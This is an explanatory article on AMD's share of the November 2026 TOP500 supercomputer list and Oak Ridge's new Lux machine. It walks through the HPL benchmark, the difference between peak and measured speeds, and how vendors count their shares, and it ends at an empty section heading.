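# AMD's share of the November 2026 TOP500 list and the Lux supercomputer

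## The November 2026 list and the arrival of Lux

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted a test result, with a new edition every June and November. TOP500 (2026) announced the 68th edition on 16 November 2026 at SC26, a supercomputing conference in Chicago. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the list at number 14. Its main chips come from the American company AMD. On the same day, Roach (2026) credited AMD with more than 40 percent of the list in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*.

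The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), the part of the laboratory that runs Lux, reports that the machine reached 220.79 petaflop/s on the test, or about 220 thousand trillion calculations a second. Lux is the first major machine of the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US Department of Energy launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Four days after the list came out, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the machine was live.

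The phrase "over 40% of new TOP500 list" could mean a share of all 500 machines on the new list, or a share of only those that were not on the previous one. AMD had published both kinds of number for the June edition. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, the company counted its chips in 191 listed systems and in 41 percent of the new entries. Forty percent of the whole November list would be 200 machines, while 40 percent of the 27 new machines would be about eleven.

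### Nodes, chips and flops

A supercomputer is many computers wired together to work on one problem. Each computer, called a node, is a server with its own processors and memory. Lux has more than 500 nodes.

Every node has at least one CPU, the general-purpose processor also found in laptops. It runs the operating system, reads the data and controls the order of operations. In most of the fastest machines, each node also has several GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic while the CPUs supply them with data. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw computer graphics, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A lot of physics and nearly all of modern AI require the same kind of calculation. "Accelerator" is a slightly broader term for any chip that takes over the heavy arithmetic. Lux has eight GPUs in each node.

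The network between the nodes matters almost as much as the chips. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each node a few of them. A node can calculate how the air in its own blocks will move over the next minute, but wind crosses borders, so the nodes have to swap the values along their edges after every step. If the network is slow, the chips sit idle until those values arrive. This is why supercomputer makers advertise their networks alongside their processors, and why the official description of a listed machine names the network too.

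The list measures speed in floating-point operations per second. Scientific work involves very large and very small numbers, so a computer stores each one as a string of digits plus an exponent that fixes where the point goes, much as a chemist writes 6.02 × 10²³. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or flop. A petaflop/s is a thousand trillion of these a second, and an exaflop/s is a million trillion. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second without sleeping, they would need about 319 days to do what Lux did in one second of the test.

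A computer's measured speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The TOP500 speeds are for 64-bit numbers (FP64), the usual precision for physical simulations. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, which are often good enough for AI, so the same machine can have several valid speeds that differ enormously.

### The list and its compilers

The TOP500 is an unofficial list compiled by a small group of computer scientists in Germany and the United States. Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim started it with Erich Strohmaier, and Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee contributed Linpack, the software behind the test. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the first list, in 1993, was a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. The compilers made a second list later that year for a conference in the United States, found the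 comparison between the two useful, and have continued since.

To get a machine onto the list, its owner runs High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that times the solution of a large system of linear equations, and submits the result. Submission is voluntary, so even a very fast machine does not appear if its owner submits no result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the five hundred machines that "happened to submit" results. The current leader, LineShine in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place.

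A machine's rank can fall while its speed stays the same. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, fell from tenth place in November 2025 to twelfth in June 2026 and thirteenth in November 2026, only because faster machines entered above it. For the same reason, the slowest machines drop off the list altogether. The minimum speed needed to make the list was 2.66 petaflop/s in June. It rose to 2.857 petaflop/s in November, according to a Russian account of the release, ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026; roughly, "The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise"). Lux runs at about 77 times that speed, so it is in no danger of dropping off the list for some years.

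The compilers also publish the Green500, which ranks the same machines by how much arithmetic they do per watt. Size matters little in this ranking, and the winner in June was KAIROS, a small French machine that ranked 446th on the main list.

### The companies

Three American chip companies account for most of the processors in the upper part of the list. AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) designs both main kinds of chip, EPYC server CPUs and Instinct data-center GPUs, and Lux uses both. Intel is AMD's older and larger rival in CPUs, and its processors are still in about half of the 500 machines. Nvidia is the leading maker of GPUs for AI. It has more recently begun to make CPUs too, and its GH200, or Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU, appears repeatedly among the top systems.

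Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds supercomputers around other companies' processors, supplying the cabinets, the cooling and often its own network, Slingshot. Six of the ten fastest machines are on HPE platforms. Some of those six run on AMD chips, one on Nvidia's and one on Intel's, so a reader can infer very little from the builder's name about who made the processors.

A machine can also use chips from more than one company. Eagle, which Microsoft runs as part of its Azure cloud, has Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so both companies can fairly count it. The shares that vendors announce can therefore add up to well over 100 percent even if each one is accurate.

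### The leading machines

The ten fastest machines are the same in November as in June, so their speeds below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for the June edition. The speed for HANGANG is from ServerNews and the one for Lux is from OLCF. LUMI and Leonardo were eleventh and twelfth in June. Their June speeds put them eleventh and thirteenth in November, with the two newcomers twelfth and fourteenth.

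| Rank | Machine | Country | Speed on HPL (petaflop/s) | Maker of the main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2,198.4 | Custom Chinese CPU (LX2) |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1,809.0 | AMD |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1,353.0 | AMD |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1,012.0 | Intel |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000.0 | Nvidia |
| 6 | HPC7 | Italy | 571.5 | AMD |
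| 7 | Eagle | United States | 561.2 | Intel (CPUs), Nvidia (GPUs) |
| 8 | HPC6 | Italy | 477.9 | AMD |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 442.0 | Fujitsu |
| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 434.9 | Nvidia |
| 11 | LUMI | Finland | 379.7 | AMD |
| 12 | HANGANG | South Korea | 342.6 | Nvidia |
| 13 | Leonardo | Italy | 241.2 | Intel (CPUs), Nvidia (GPUs) |
| 14 | Lux | United States | 220.8 | AMD |

The first five machines each reach an exaflop/s, though JUPITER Booster only just does, and the sixth reaches little more than half that speed. Together the top ten supply about half of the combined speed of all 500, which ServerNews puts at 19.57 exaflop/s. Lux is roughly a tenth as fast as LineShine, but only 27 machines on the list reach 100 petaflop/s, and Lux reaches twice that speed.

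Of these fourteen machines, only LineShine and Fugaku have no GPUs. LineShine, built by the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, reached first place with CPUs alone. It has 13,789,440 processor cores (a core is a part of a chip that can run its own stream of instructions), with 304 on each of its 45,360 chips. It draws about 42 megawatts, compared with just under 30 for El Capitan. It is the first Chinese machine to lead the list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017.

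HPC6 and HPC7 belong to Eni, an Italian energy company, and Eagle belongs to Microsoft. Public research bodies run most of the others. HANGANG is South Korea's sixth national supercomputer, and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information held its launch ceremony on 2 November, two weeks before the list came out. HANGANG was the fastest of the new machines, and Lux was the second fastest.

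AMD's chips are in six of these fourteen machines, more than any other company's. Nvidia's are in five, including Eagle and Leonardo, which also use Intel chips. These counts fairly describe the top of the list but not the other 486 machines, most of which are far smaller.

### Oak Ridge and the Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy (DOE) ultimately owns the machines at numbers 2, 3, 4 and 14. The department is responsible for American nuclear weapons as well as energy research, and its national laboratories have bought very large computers for decades. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore in California, and Aurora is at Argonne in Illinois. Frontier and Lux are both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), where OLCF operates them for the department.

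Fourteenth place is unusual for Oak Ridge. OLCF has installed seven flagship machines since 2004, and the last four, Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier, were each once the fastest in the world, according to its *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass one exaflop/s in FP64, and it is still about six times as fast as Lux on HPL.

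But Discovery, not Lux, is supposed to succeed Frontier as Oak Ridge's flagship. The department announced both machines in October 2025, and the laboratory presented Lux as a way to get AI computing to scientists quickly. A machine with that purpose could do its job very well and still come fourteenth on a list that ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic.

### Two speeds for one machine

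The speed that news reports give for a supercomputer often differs from the one on the list. Telecompaper's *South Korea launches 614-petaflop national supercomputer* is a recent example, since the machine, HANGANG, took twelfth place two weeks later with 342.6 petaflop/s.

TOP500 publishes two speeds for every machine. Rmax is the speed the machine reached when its operators ran HPL, and it alone decides the rank. Rpeak is the speed the chips could reach in theory if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. The 614 petaflops for HANGANG are probably Rpeak. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* notes that Lawrence Livermore credits El Capitan with 2.821 exaflops, while its measured speed is 1.809. El Capitan would still rank first by Rpeak, since LineShine's is 2.736 exaflops. LineShine leads because it reached about 80 percent of its peak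 on HPL, while El Capitan reached only about 64 percent.

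## What a place on the TOP500 measures

No machine on the list reaches its peak speed on HPL, because of the nature of the calculation. The program fills a square table of numbers, the matrix A, and a single column, b, with random values, then solves Ax = b for the column x. If the matrix has n rows, this means solving n equations for n unknowns. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically none of its entries are zero, so practically every unknown appears in every equation.

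### How HPL solves the equations

HPL uses the elimination method taught in school, on a vast scale. To solve x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 3y = 10, for example, it finds the largest coefficient in the x column, the 4, and moves that equation to the top. This step, called partial pivoting, avoids division by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The program then subtracts a quarter of the top equation from the other one, which eliminates x and leaves 1.25y = 2.5, so y is 2. Putting that back into the top equation gives x = 1.

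With n equations, the program does this for each unknown in turn. The multipliers it uses (the quarter, in the example) form a triangular matrix L, and the equations that remain form another triangular matrix, U. The product of L and U is A with its rows reordered, which is why mathematicians call the method LU factorization. The program then finds x with two quick rounds of substitution.

Almost all of the work is in the subtractions. When k unknowns remain, removing one of them changes about k² entries, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2k² over all the steps comes to about (2/3)n³ operations, and the substitutions add about 2n². HPL calculates the speed from that count:

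speed = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / time

The count always comes from this formula, not from counters in the chips, so unnecessary arithmetic doesn't raise it. Doubling n requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much memory.

### The rules

Submitters may choose any n, tune the program, and replace parts of it with faster code for their own chips. Entries therefore list the software as well as the hardware. TOP500's *LUMI*, the entry for the Finnish machine at number 11, lists math libraries from AMD and Intel.

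Two shortcuts are against the rules. One is Strassen's method, a way of multiplying matrices with fewer operations than usual. A machine that used it would get credit under the formula for arithmetic it never did. The other is to solve the equations roughly with short, fast numbers and then polish the answer. HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout. (FP64 emulation, which builds 64-bit results out of many shorter operations, is a different technique.)

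After the clock stops, the program multiplies A by its answer x and compares the product with b. The difference has to pass this test:

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε (‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) n) < 16

The double bars denote size, measured by the largest row sum for a matrix and the largest entry for a column. ε, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, is the rounding error of a single 64-bit operation. However fast a machine is, it passes only if its error is no larger than ordinary 64-bit rounding would produce.

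Owners often spend weeks tuning the run with the manufacturer's engineers before they submit a result. The list's compilers can check and reject results, but they do not run the test themselves. Owners can also rerun the test and submit a new result. TOP500 listed El Capitan at 1,742 petaflop/s in November 2024, and the machine has since reached 1,809 using about 3 percent more cores.

### One run, worked through

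OLCF gives the total memory of Lux's GPUs as 1.1 petabytes, or 1.1 thousand trillion bytes. Suppose, as an illustration, that the matrix filled 80 percent of it:

- The matrix takes up 0.88 petabytes. A 64-bit number occupies eight bytes, so there is room for 110 trillion numbers.
- The matrix is square, so n is the square root of 110 trillion, or about 10.5 million.
- (2/3)n³ is then about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The 2n² term adds only 2.2 × 10¹⁴, about a thousandth of a second's work for Lux.
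- At the measured 220.79 petaflop/s, the run takes about 3,480 seconds, or 58 minutes.

OLCF has not published the size of the matrix used in Lux's run. If the matrix filled the GPU memory completely, the run would have taken about 81 minutes at the same speed. Other machines' entries list the matrix size as Nmax, so the same formula can be used to calculate their run times. LUMI's matrix had 13,685,760 rows, which gives 75 minutes. El Capitan's in November 2024 had 25,446,528 rows, which gives about 105 minutes. Tuolumne, a smaller machine related to El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, is close to Lux in speed. TOP500 lists it at 208.1 petaflop/s with 8,294,400 rows, so its run took only about 30 minutes.

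Submitters prefer big matrices because the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data. In the illustrated run, Lux would do about seven million operations for every number in the matrix. A GPU can fetch a block of numbers from memory once and do many operations on it before fetching the next, so its arithmetic units are rarely idle. They are idle more often when the matrix is small. The University of Cambridge has a machine with the same GPU model as Lux. TOP500 lists its best result with 4,644,864 rows, and half that speed with 3,091,200 rows. If the second figure is right, making the matrix a third narrower halved the speed, which is a surprisingly steep drop.

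### Where the rest of the peak goes

Lux's specification lists 317 petaflop/s for 64-bit work, which is the sum of its GPUs' rated speeds. Its measured speed of 220.79 petaflop/s is about 70 percent of that. The table makes the same comparison for other machines, and all its figures come from TOP500 except Lux's peak. The other machines include one with Nvidia B200 GPUs, at a site listed as SDS AI, and one without GPUs at Idaho National Laboratory.

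| Machine | Main chips | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDS AI | Nvidia B200 GPUs | 33.6 | 38.6 | 87% |
| Fugaku | Fujitsu CPUs | 442.0 | 537.2 | 82% |
| JUPITER Booster | Nvidia GH200 | 1,000.0 | 1,226.3 | 82% |
| LineShine | LX2 CPUs | 2,198.4 | 2,735.8 | 80% |
| HPC6 | AMD MI250X GPUs | 477.9 | 607.0 | 79% |
| Cambridge | AMD MI355X GPUs | 34.8 | 46.2 | 75% |
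| Idaho | AMD EPYC CPUs | 20.8 | 28.3 | 73% |
| Tuolumne | AMD MI300A | 208.1 | 288.9 | 72% |
| Lux | AMD MI355X GPUs | 220.8 | 317 (specification) | 70% |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1,809.0 | 2,821.1 | 64% |
| Aurora | Intel GPUs | 1,012.0 | 1,980.0 | 51% |

Machines without GPUs don't always come closer to their peak than machines with them. JUPITER Booster, which has GPUs, comes slightly closer than LineShine, which has none. The Idaho machine also has no GPUs, and it does worse.

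Much of the loss comes from the order of the work. HPL cuts the matrix into blocks and spreads them over all the nodes. At each stage, a few of the GPUs eliminate a narrow strip of columns, which involves searching for the largest coefficients and relatively little arithmetic. They send the results across the network to the others, and nodes swap rows. The GPUs have to wait for these steps before they can all update the rest of the matrix, which they do at close to full speed. Good versions of the program start on the next strip while the update is running, which avoids much of the delay. Toward the end, though, the remaining matrix is small, and each GPU has too little arithmetic left to keep it busy during the wait. Chips also tend to lower their clock speed under a heavy load to stay within their power limit, and the theoretical peak usually doesn't reflect this.

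All of this is harder on bigger machines, so they tend to reach a smaller share of their peak speed. Four machines that use AMD's MI300A, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU, allow a fairly clean comparison because they have the same listed peak per core. Portage, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise runs for itself, reached 76 percent of its peak, with a TOP500 speed of 24.5 petaflop/s. Tuolumne reached 72 percent at 208 petaflop/s, HPC7 reached 66 percent at 572, and El Capitan reached 64 percent at 1,809. Lux fits the same pattern, at 70 percent compared with 75 percent for the much smaller Cambridge machine. Those two also have different networks, Ethernet in Lux and InfiniBand at Cambridge, so size may not be the only cause.

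Rpeak is also less reliable than Rmax. Frontier and HPC6 use the same CPU and GPU models, yet TOP500 lists about 17 percent more peak speed per core for Frontier. That accounts for most of the difference between Frontier's 66 percent of peak and HPC6's 79. Lux's 70 percent is uncertain too. It is based on a peak of 317 petaflop/s, which leaves out the CPUs. An official Rpeak may include them, which would lower the percentage. However, OLCF notes that full-system jobs may have to use fewer than 4,000 GPUs because some nodes run permanent services. If the HPL run also left out some nodes, the GPUs it used reached more than 70 percent of their peak.

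A different efficiency would have changed Lux's rank only slightly. At Cambridge's 75 percent of peak, Lux would have reached about 239 petaflop/s and still placed fourteenth, just behind Leonardo at 241.2. At El Capitan's 64 percent, it would have reached about 203 petaflop/s and fallen behind Tuolumne. No amount of tuning could have put Lux in twelfth place, because HANGANG's measured speed is higher than Lux's specified peak.

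### Three other ways to rank the same machines

The TOP500 project also publishes results for two other benchmarks, HPCG and HPL-MxP. The Green500 ranks systems by their HPL speed divided by the power they use.

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) also solves a large system of equations, but a sparse one, in which nearly every entry is zero. Such systems are common in physics. For example, the temperature at one point in a block of metal depends directly on the temperature at the points next to it, and hardly at all on points far away. In HPCG, each equation involves at most 27 unknowns, one for a point in a three-dimensional grid and the rest for its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes, each of which has to read the matrix from memory again.

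That makes memory the bottleneck. Each entry typically takes up twelve bytes, eight for the number and four for its position, and the chip does only two operations with it. Each of Lux's GPUs can read 8 trillion bytes a second, enough for about 1.3 trillion operations. It is rated at 78 trillion 64-bit operations a second. By this rough estimate, a GPU in Lux could reach less than 2 percent of its rated speed on such a problem, however well the program was written, and 4,000 of them together would reach about 5 petaflop/s.

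The published scores are in that range. LineShine's 22 petaflop/s on HPCG is 1 percent of its HPL speed, and the figure is also about 1 percent for the Idaho machine, 1.2 percent for LUMI and 1.1 percent for Portage. Open Systems' *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026; roughly, "China still leads the Top500") ranks LineShine first on HPCG in November, followed by El Capitan with 17.41 petaflop/s and Fugaku with 16. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026; roughly, "All-CPU Chinese supercomputer LineShine stays first in the world") puts HANGANG, twelfth on the main list, eighth on HPCG with 4.29 petaflop/s.

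HPL-MxP, by contrast, favours machines with fast low-precision arithmetic. It allows the second of the shortcuts that HPL forbids. The machine factorizes a dense matrix in low-precision arithmetic, such as 16-bit, to get a rough answer. It then calculates the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, uses the rough factors to estimate a correction, and repeats these two steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. The speed formula still counts the full (2/3)n³ operations, so the score can be many times higher than on HPL.

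Open Systems reports that El Capitan leads HPL-MxP in November with 16.7 exaflop/s, ahead of Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4. LineShine came only fourth in June. Its HPL-MxP speed was 3.6 times its HPL speed, compared with about nine times for El Capitan, and TOP500 attributes the smaller gain to LineShine's lack of accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank and uses Nvidia B200 GPUs, had the largest gain, a factor of 24.4. It was 21st on the main list in June and seventh on HPL-MxP.

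Machines with recent chips tend to rank higher on the Green500, and among machines of the same design, smaller ones usually do. KAIROS led in June with 73.28 gigaflops per watt (a gigaflop is a billion operations per second). The next two machines have the same design and are larger. TOP500 attributes the order of the three to size, which explains why KAIROS is first but not why ROMEO-2025, in second place, ranks above the smaller machine in third. Eight of June's ten most efficient machines had Nvidia GPUs and two had AMD's.

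Power figures are not always comparable. KAIROS's listed speed divided by its listed power gives about 66 gigaflops per watt, not 73. The higher figure probably comes from a separate run that its owner submitted, tuned to save electricity. Some sites also measure power more thoroughly than others. LUMI's and Tuolumne's entries give "level 2" measurements, while Portage's and the Idaho machine's are level 1, which lets a site measure part of a machine and estimate the total from that.

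The table below uses TOP500's June results. The HPCG and HPL-MxP results for the top three were the same in November. For most machines, the last column is HPL speed divided by listed power. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the November list, gives the same efficiencies for LineShine and El Capitan.

| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gigaflops per watt on HPL |
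|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198.4 | 22.0 | 7.9 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | 1,809.0 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | 1,353.0 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | 1,012.0 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000.0 | not submitted | 7.9 | 63.3 |
| Fugaku | 442.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| Lux | 220.8 | none published | none published | none published |
| CHIE-4 | 135.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | no power listed |

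OLCF gives no HPCG or HPL-MxP score for Lux, and no power figure for calculating its efficiency. Lux would probably do best on HPL-MxP, since its specification lists 20 exaflop/s for AI training with 8-bit numbers. CHIE-4's jump from 21st to seventh is an encouraging precedent, but it is little help in predicting Lux's exact score.

### Does a high rank mean more science?

There is a reasonable case that a high place on the TOP500 reflects a machine's ability to do real research. An HPL run uses thousands of GPUs for about an hour, and a single serious fault can ruin it. Finishing with an accurate answer shows that the machine's chips, memory, network and cooling work together under full load, which large simulations also require. Some research, such as quantum chemistry, also uses dense matrices. Machines that do well on HPL tend to do well on HPCG too. In June, nine of the top ten machines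 on HPCG were among the top twelve on the main list.

But size explains much of that agreement, because a machine with ten times as many chips will usually be faster at almost anything. Among machines of roughly similar size, HPL can be badly misleading. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but Fugaku is nearly three times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. A climate scientist who chose between them by rank could easily choose the wrong one. Similarly, LineShine is faster than El Capitan on HPL, but El Capitan is about twice as fast on HPL-MxP.

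The basic objection to HPL is that few scientific programs resemble it. Many spend most of their time moving data, as HPCG does, and some spend it waiting for the network or storage. TOP500's compilers largely accept this, and describe HPCG as a measure of "data-intensive, real-world application patterns rather than raw floating-point throughput". HPCG is also an imperfect stand-in for scientific programs, since it represents only one kind and does not measure the fast matrix arithmetic that AI needs.

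Defenders of HPL can answer that, unlike the alternatives, it has a long record of results that people can compare. The fastest machine on the first list, in 1993, reached 59.7 gigaflop/s, and LineShine is about 37 million times as fast at the same kind of problem. All 500 machines have an HPL score, while JUPITER Booster, the fifth fastest in the world, had no submitted HPCG result by June. The record is also useful to people who care little about the ranks. The Next Platform, for example, goes through the new machines on each edition to see what supercomputer centres are buying.

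This is a good reason to keep running HPL, but it does not answer the objection, because a consistent record shows only how much faster computers have become at one calculation. The record of that growth is also becoming less complete, because so much new hardware goes into AI data centres whose operators never submit results.

The programs a machine runs are better evidence of its scientific value. For LineShine, 翁 reports that 22 applications have run at full scale, each on the order of ten million cores, and that programmers have adapted more than 220 to the machine. One of them, XLSDFT, was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific work on supercomputers. Such evidence is hard to turn into a ranking because no two machines run the same set of programs. Lux went live only in November, so there has been little time to gather such evidence for it.

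## What "over 40 percent" counts

"Over 40 percent" refers to AMD's share of the whole November list. By AMD's count, it is in 202 of the 500 machines, or 40.4 percent. The claim is also true of the new machines alone, since AMD has at least 44 percent of those. TOP500's own count is slightly lower. According to ServerNews, it found AMD processors in 199 machines, or 39.8 percent.

### A rise of 14 percent, or 5 points

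The full headline of Roach's article includes the claim that AMD is "up 14% since last year". Peddie writes in *AMD retains first place on the Top500 list* that AMD counted 177 machines in November 2025. The increase from 177 to 202 machines is 14 percent, but AMD's share of the list rose only 5 percentage points, from 35.4 to 40.4 percent. A gain of 14 percentage points would have brought AMD to 247 machines, nearly as many as Intel has.

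The headline also helps check the count of 202, because only 201 or 202 machines would be both more than 40 percent of the list and, after rounding, 14 percent more than 177.

AMD counted 172 machines in June 2025 (AMD, 2025) and 191 in June 2026 (AMD, 2026). The table lists AMD's counts alongside TOP500's figures for AMD and Intel.

| Edition | AMD's own count | AMD's share by that count | TOP500's count for AMD | Intel's share (TOP500) |
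|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 172 | 34.4% | – | – |
| November 2025 | 177 | 35.4% | 178 | 57.0% |
| June 2026 | 191 | 38.2% | 192 | 53.2% |
| November 2026 | 202 | 40.4% | 199 | 50.4% |

GIXtools' *Winners and losers in the Top500 supercomputer ranking* lists 224 machines with Intel Xeon processors and 162 with AMD EPYC processors for June 2025. Those counts exclude a group of "other" processors, so they don't belong in the same columns.

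AMD's count was one machine below TOP500's in both November 2025 and June 2026, and it is now three above. The reason is unclear. AMD may include machines that pair its GPUs with another company's CPUs, which TOP500's processor count leaves out, but then its count should have been at least as high as TOP500's in June too. Or AMD may have worked from an early version of the list. The title stored in the page data of Roach's article still carries an embargo note, so reporters probably had the figures before the list came out.

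The two counts differ by three machines out of 500, which matters mainly because one count puts AMD's share above 40 percent and the other puts it below. By TOP500's count, AMD gained 21 machines over the year, a 12 percent increase that raised its share of the list by 4.2 percentage points.

Intel lost more than AMD gained in the same year, falling from 285 machines to 252, or 6.6 percentage points. Part of the difference went to Nvidia, whose Grace CPU is now in 32 machines, or 6.4 percent of the list. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算* (2026; roughly, "TOP500 adds 28 supercomputers"), a Chinese analysis of the November list, puts Intel's share in November 2021 at 82 percent.

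### The share of new machines

According to Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* (2026), AMD's 41 percent share in June was 18 of the 44 new machines. AMD also announced then that it was up 11 percent in a year. That rise was in its total, since 191 is 11 percent more than the 172 of June 2025. Roach's headline also combines a share with a one-year rise, and the rise matches AMD's totals for the whole list. The share therefore very likely refers to the whole list too.

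For the new machines in November, the best count is 东方财富网's. The analysis picks out every machine whose first edition was November 2026 and arrives at 28, although TOP500 gives 27. Sorted by the maker of the CPU, they are:

- AMD: 13
- Intel: 7
- Nvidia: 7
- Hygon, a Chinese company: 1

Thirteen out of 28 is 46 percent. With TOP500's total of 27, AMD's share is 44 percent (12 machines) if the extra machine is AMD's and 48 percent (13 machines) if it isn't. All three figures are above 40 percent, so a reader who thought the headline referred to new machines would have misunderstood AMD's claim but still believed something true.

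The statement would also have been less impressive than it sounds. Between June and November, AMD's share of new machines rose from 41 to 46 percent, even though the number of new AMD machines fell from 18 to 13. The share rose because the total number of new machines fell by a larger proportion.

The share of the whole list moves much more slowly because it includes machines that customers bought years ago. The most common processor on the November list is still the EPYC 7763, which AMD released in 2021. It is in 34 machines, and the older EPYC 7742 is in 26. Together they make up nearly a third of AMD's total.

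AMD's share also depends on how many machines drop off the list. By TOP500's count, AMD's total rose by only seven in November, so if 13 new machines use its processors, about six others must have dropped off. Intel's total fell by 14 even though seven new machines use its processors, so about 21 must have dropped off. AMD's share would have risen slightly even if only seven new machines had used its processors, the same number as Intel.

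Another problem with counting machines is that owners can list parts of one installation separately. Capacity reports that the two Cambridge systems that entered in June, at numbers 67 and 68, are part of a supercomputer called Zenith. AMD's 18 of 44 includes both. If they had counted as one machine, AMD would have had 17 of 43, or just under 40 percent.

HANGANG, a national supercomputer in South Korea, is on the list as two machines, one counted in Nvidia's total and one in AMD's. The main part, at number 12, uses Nvidia CPUs and GPUs. HANGANG-CPU, a companion section without GPUs, uses AMD's EPYC 9745.

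### What "powered by" means

AMD's announcements describe machines as "powered by" AMD. That description clearly fits El Capitan, since AMD makes both its CPUs and its GPUs, but most of the machines AMD counts are different. In June, TOP500 found AMD's Instinct GPUs in only 32 machines. AMD counted 191 machines then, and in at least 159 of them it supplied the CPUs but no GPUs or other accelerators.

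How much of the computing AMD's chips do depends on the machine. In a machine with AMD CPUs and no GPUs, they do all of it. If the machine also has Nvidia GPUs, the GPUs do most of the calculating, and AMD's chips mostly feed them data. Two German machines, Otus and Capella, combine AMD EPYC CPUs with Nvidia H100 GPUs. In June, AMD named both among its four machines in the top ten of the Green500. Nvidia reported that the top eight, which include Otus and Capella, all run on its GPUs. Both companies were right, since the two machines use chips from each.

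The new machines in November show the same pattern. Of the 13 with AMD CPUs, five have no GPUs. The figures in 东方财富网's analysis imply that at least six of the other eight have Nvidia GPUs, because 20 of the 28 new machines use Nvidia GPUs and at most 14 of those have Intel or Nvidia CPUs. That leaves at most two new machines with both AMD CPUs and AMD GPUs, including Lux, AMD's best-known new machine.

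The Next Platform (2025) describes a machine with the opposite combination, Maximus, which has Intel Xeon CPUs and AMD MI300X GPUs. TOP500's processor statistics count such a machine under Intel. AMD could reasonably count Maximus too, and has a stronger claim to it than to Capella because AMD's chips do most of the arithmetic in Maximus.

#### The Hygon case

The one new Chinese machine, CTyun HPC, raises the separate question of whether a company should get credit for a chip derived from its design. China Telecom's cloud business submitted the machine, which has 56-core Hygon C86 7493 CPUs and C588 accelerators from another Chinese company, MetaX.

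Hygon's processors began with a 2016 licence, under which AMD shared the design of its Zen cores with a Chinese joint venture. Hygon's first server chips were closely related to AMD's first EPYC. ServerNews notes that Hygon chips last appeared on the list in November 2018, when the resemblance was still strong, so someone could have argued then that the machine using them ran on AMD technology.

That argument is weak today. AMD neither made nor sold the chips in CTyun HPC, and 东方财富网 lists Hygon separately from AMD. Adding the machine to AMD's total would also change little, since it would only raise AMD's count among the 28 new machines from 13 to 14, or half, and its share of the whole list by 0.2 percentage points.

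#### Nvidia's 81 percent

Nvidia uses a much broader definition than AMD does. NVIDIA announced in June that its technology runs 81 percent of the list, or about 405 machines, and that this was 17 more than on the previous edition. It also gave a breakdown:

- 376 machines use its networking equipment
- 238 have its GPUs
- 26 have its Grace CPUs

These add up to more than 405 because many machines use more than one Nvidia product. The total clearly includes networking, because even if no machine had both a Grace CPU and an Nvidia GPU, the two groups would come to only 264 machines, or 53 percent. Grace usually comes paired with an Nvidia GPU, so the share of machines with any Nvidia processor is probably closer to 48 percent. Roughly 140 machines or more are in Nvidia's total only because of their networking.

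Nvidia announced that nine of the ten most efficient machines use its technologies. Eight have its GPUs. Of the other two, Portage has AMD chips and HPE's network, so Nvidia must be counting AMD Ouranos, a French machine that belongs to Atos and was ninth on the Green500 in June. AMD Ouranos runs on AMD's MI300A, but an InfiniBand network connects its nodes, and Nvidia is the main supplier of InfiniBand.

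Counting networks is defensible, because a supercomputer with a slow network would do badly on HPL and on most scientific work. But Nvidia's 81 percent and AMD's 38 percent for the same edition measure different things, so comparing them directly would give a badly distorted picture of the two companies.

#### Why the shares exceed 100 percent

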